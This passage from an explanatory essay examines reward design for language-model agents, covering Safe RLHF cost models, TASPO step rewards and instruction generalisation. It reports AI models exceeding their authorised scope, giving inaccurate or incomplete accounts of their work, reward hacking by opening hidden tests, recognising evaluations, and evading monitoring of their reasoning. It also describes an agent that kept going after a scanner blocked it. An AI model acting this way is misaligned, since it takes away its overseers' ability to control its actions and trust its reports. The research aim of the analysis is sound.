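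Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also gave less accurate accounts of its actions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping short. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope with letting it push through obstacles.

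A reward for finished tasks would explain why the model improved at one and got worse at the other. So would greater ability, since a more capable agent can find more ways to continue when it should stop and ask. Poor memory for instructions could also contribute. OpenAI had not established the cause when it shelved the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate, and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Even if a new reward fixes the problem, the old one may not have caused it. OpenAI could test whether it did by training two copies of the model that differ only in whether the reward penalises exceeding scope.

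OpenAI treats the reward as one source of risk. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises guidelines that the company published on 29 September. In them, OpenAI advises developers not to reinforce reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways), to adjust graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and to keep the model's reasoning hidden from automated graders. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and they combine these changes with containment and live monitoring.

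### Separate models for reward and cost

Researchers had tried constrained optimisation on language models some years earlier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the language model. If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness together, the reward has to represent both with a single number.

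Dai and colleagues separated helpfulness from harmlessness in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They asked people to compare answers once on each criterion, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They maximised the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, using a multiplier that rose and fell as in the primal-dual loop. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from about 53 to about 2.5 per cent.

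Unlike the hospital robot's costs, the costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, which weakens the limit on average cost. Harmful answers have a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost, so nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 each can offset one very harmful answer with a cost of 9. A designer can prevent this by replacing negative costs with zero before averaging. The average in this example is then 0.9, and only a model that never gives a harmful answer can meet a limit of zero. But a limit of zero brings back the problem that the multiplier can never fall.

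The method's cost model also scored single answers, but for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, it would have to assess the whole path. The cost model is itself a grader, so the multiplier responds only to the violations that model detects. If it misses half of them, an agent that appears to be exactly on budget actually commits twice as many violations as the budget allows.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

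If a reward for the result ignores the path, a natural remedy is to reward individual steps. Much of the work on step rewards aims to help agents finish more tasks, and methods designed for that won't necessarily discourage violations.

Yang, Gan and colleagues' TASPO method, for example, uses a separate program to extract advice from successful runs of a task, such as which action has to come before another. The language model then calculates how likely it would have been to take each action in a run if it had been given this advice. Actions that the advice makes more likely get more of the credit when a run succeeds and less of the blame when it fails.

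Across three benchmarks and three language models, TASPO improved on GRPO by an average of 10.6 per cent. On a set of household tasks described in text, one small model's success rate rose from 74.2 to 86.3 per cent. Training the same model to match a version of itself that had extra information, without using the result as a reward, gave a success rate of 28.1 per cent.

TASPO multiplies the score of each step by a positive weight, and the weights in a run average 1, so every step in a successful run gets positive credit. If the weights can range from 0.5 to 1.5, the step that opened the hidden tests in the first GRPO example, where nothing penalised cheating, would score between +0.87 and +2.60. That step might get one of the larger weights, because it helped the agent pass and the advice comes from runs that passed.

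To discourage that step, the designer needs a term that can make its score negative even when the run succeeds. Penalising only the step is more precise than penalising the whole run, because a penalty on the run also discourages the harmless steps around it. But the grader must then recognise the violation from that step alone. OpenAI describes an agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem, and continued after a scanner blocked its first attempt. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable on its own even when the sequence is not. It therefore built a runtime monitor that tracks the whole path, unlike a filter on single actions, and can pause the session.

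### Can a model learn the rule from instructions?

Most of the theorems about expressing rules treat a reward as a table with a separate entry for each state and action, but a language model doesn't learn each entry separately. If it has learned to obey "post only to Slack" and "don't edit the tests", it may also obey a new restriction that no grader has enforced. The theorems don't cover this kind of generalization, which is the best reason to doubt that language-model agents have all of the hospital robot's difficulties.

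Instructions also make some rules easier to express. No single table of rewards worked for both the locking door and the two-way door. But a language model's input includes what the user has allowed, so one reward can penalise whatever the user has forbidden in that task. This is state augmentation again, and the hard part is building a grader that can interpret the instructions.

Some evidence suggests that such training generalises. OpenAI says that training its long-running model to remember instructions kept it aligned on longer runs, and that improving on tests based on past incidents led to safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI also built a test of whether a model exceeds its scope when a task is difficult or impossible. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without additional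 safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

These are a developer's tests of its own models, but independent results also suggest that violations aren't inevitable. The testing company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large suggest that developers' choices matter greatly, although the figures don't show which ones.

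The lowest rates may make models look better behaved than they are, since a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work.

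Generalisation doesn't contradict the theorems either, because they concern policies that are optimal for a given reward. If cheating earns more, an agent that obeys the rule anyway is not optimal, and further training on the same reward may make it less obedient. Skalse and Abate worried that imperfect training would stop an agent from following a good reward. Here the reward is bad, so imperfect training protects the user, but that protection may not survive the next round of training. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its scope in OpenAI's test, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for exceeding its scope.
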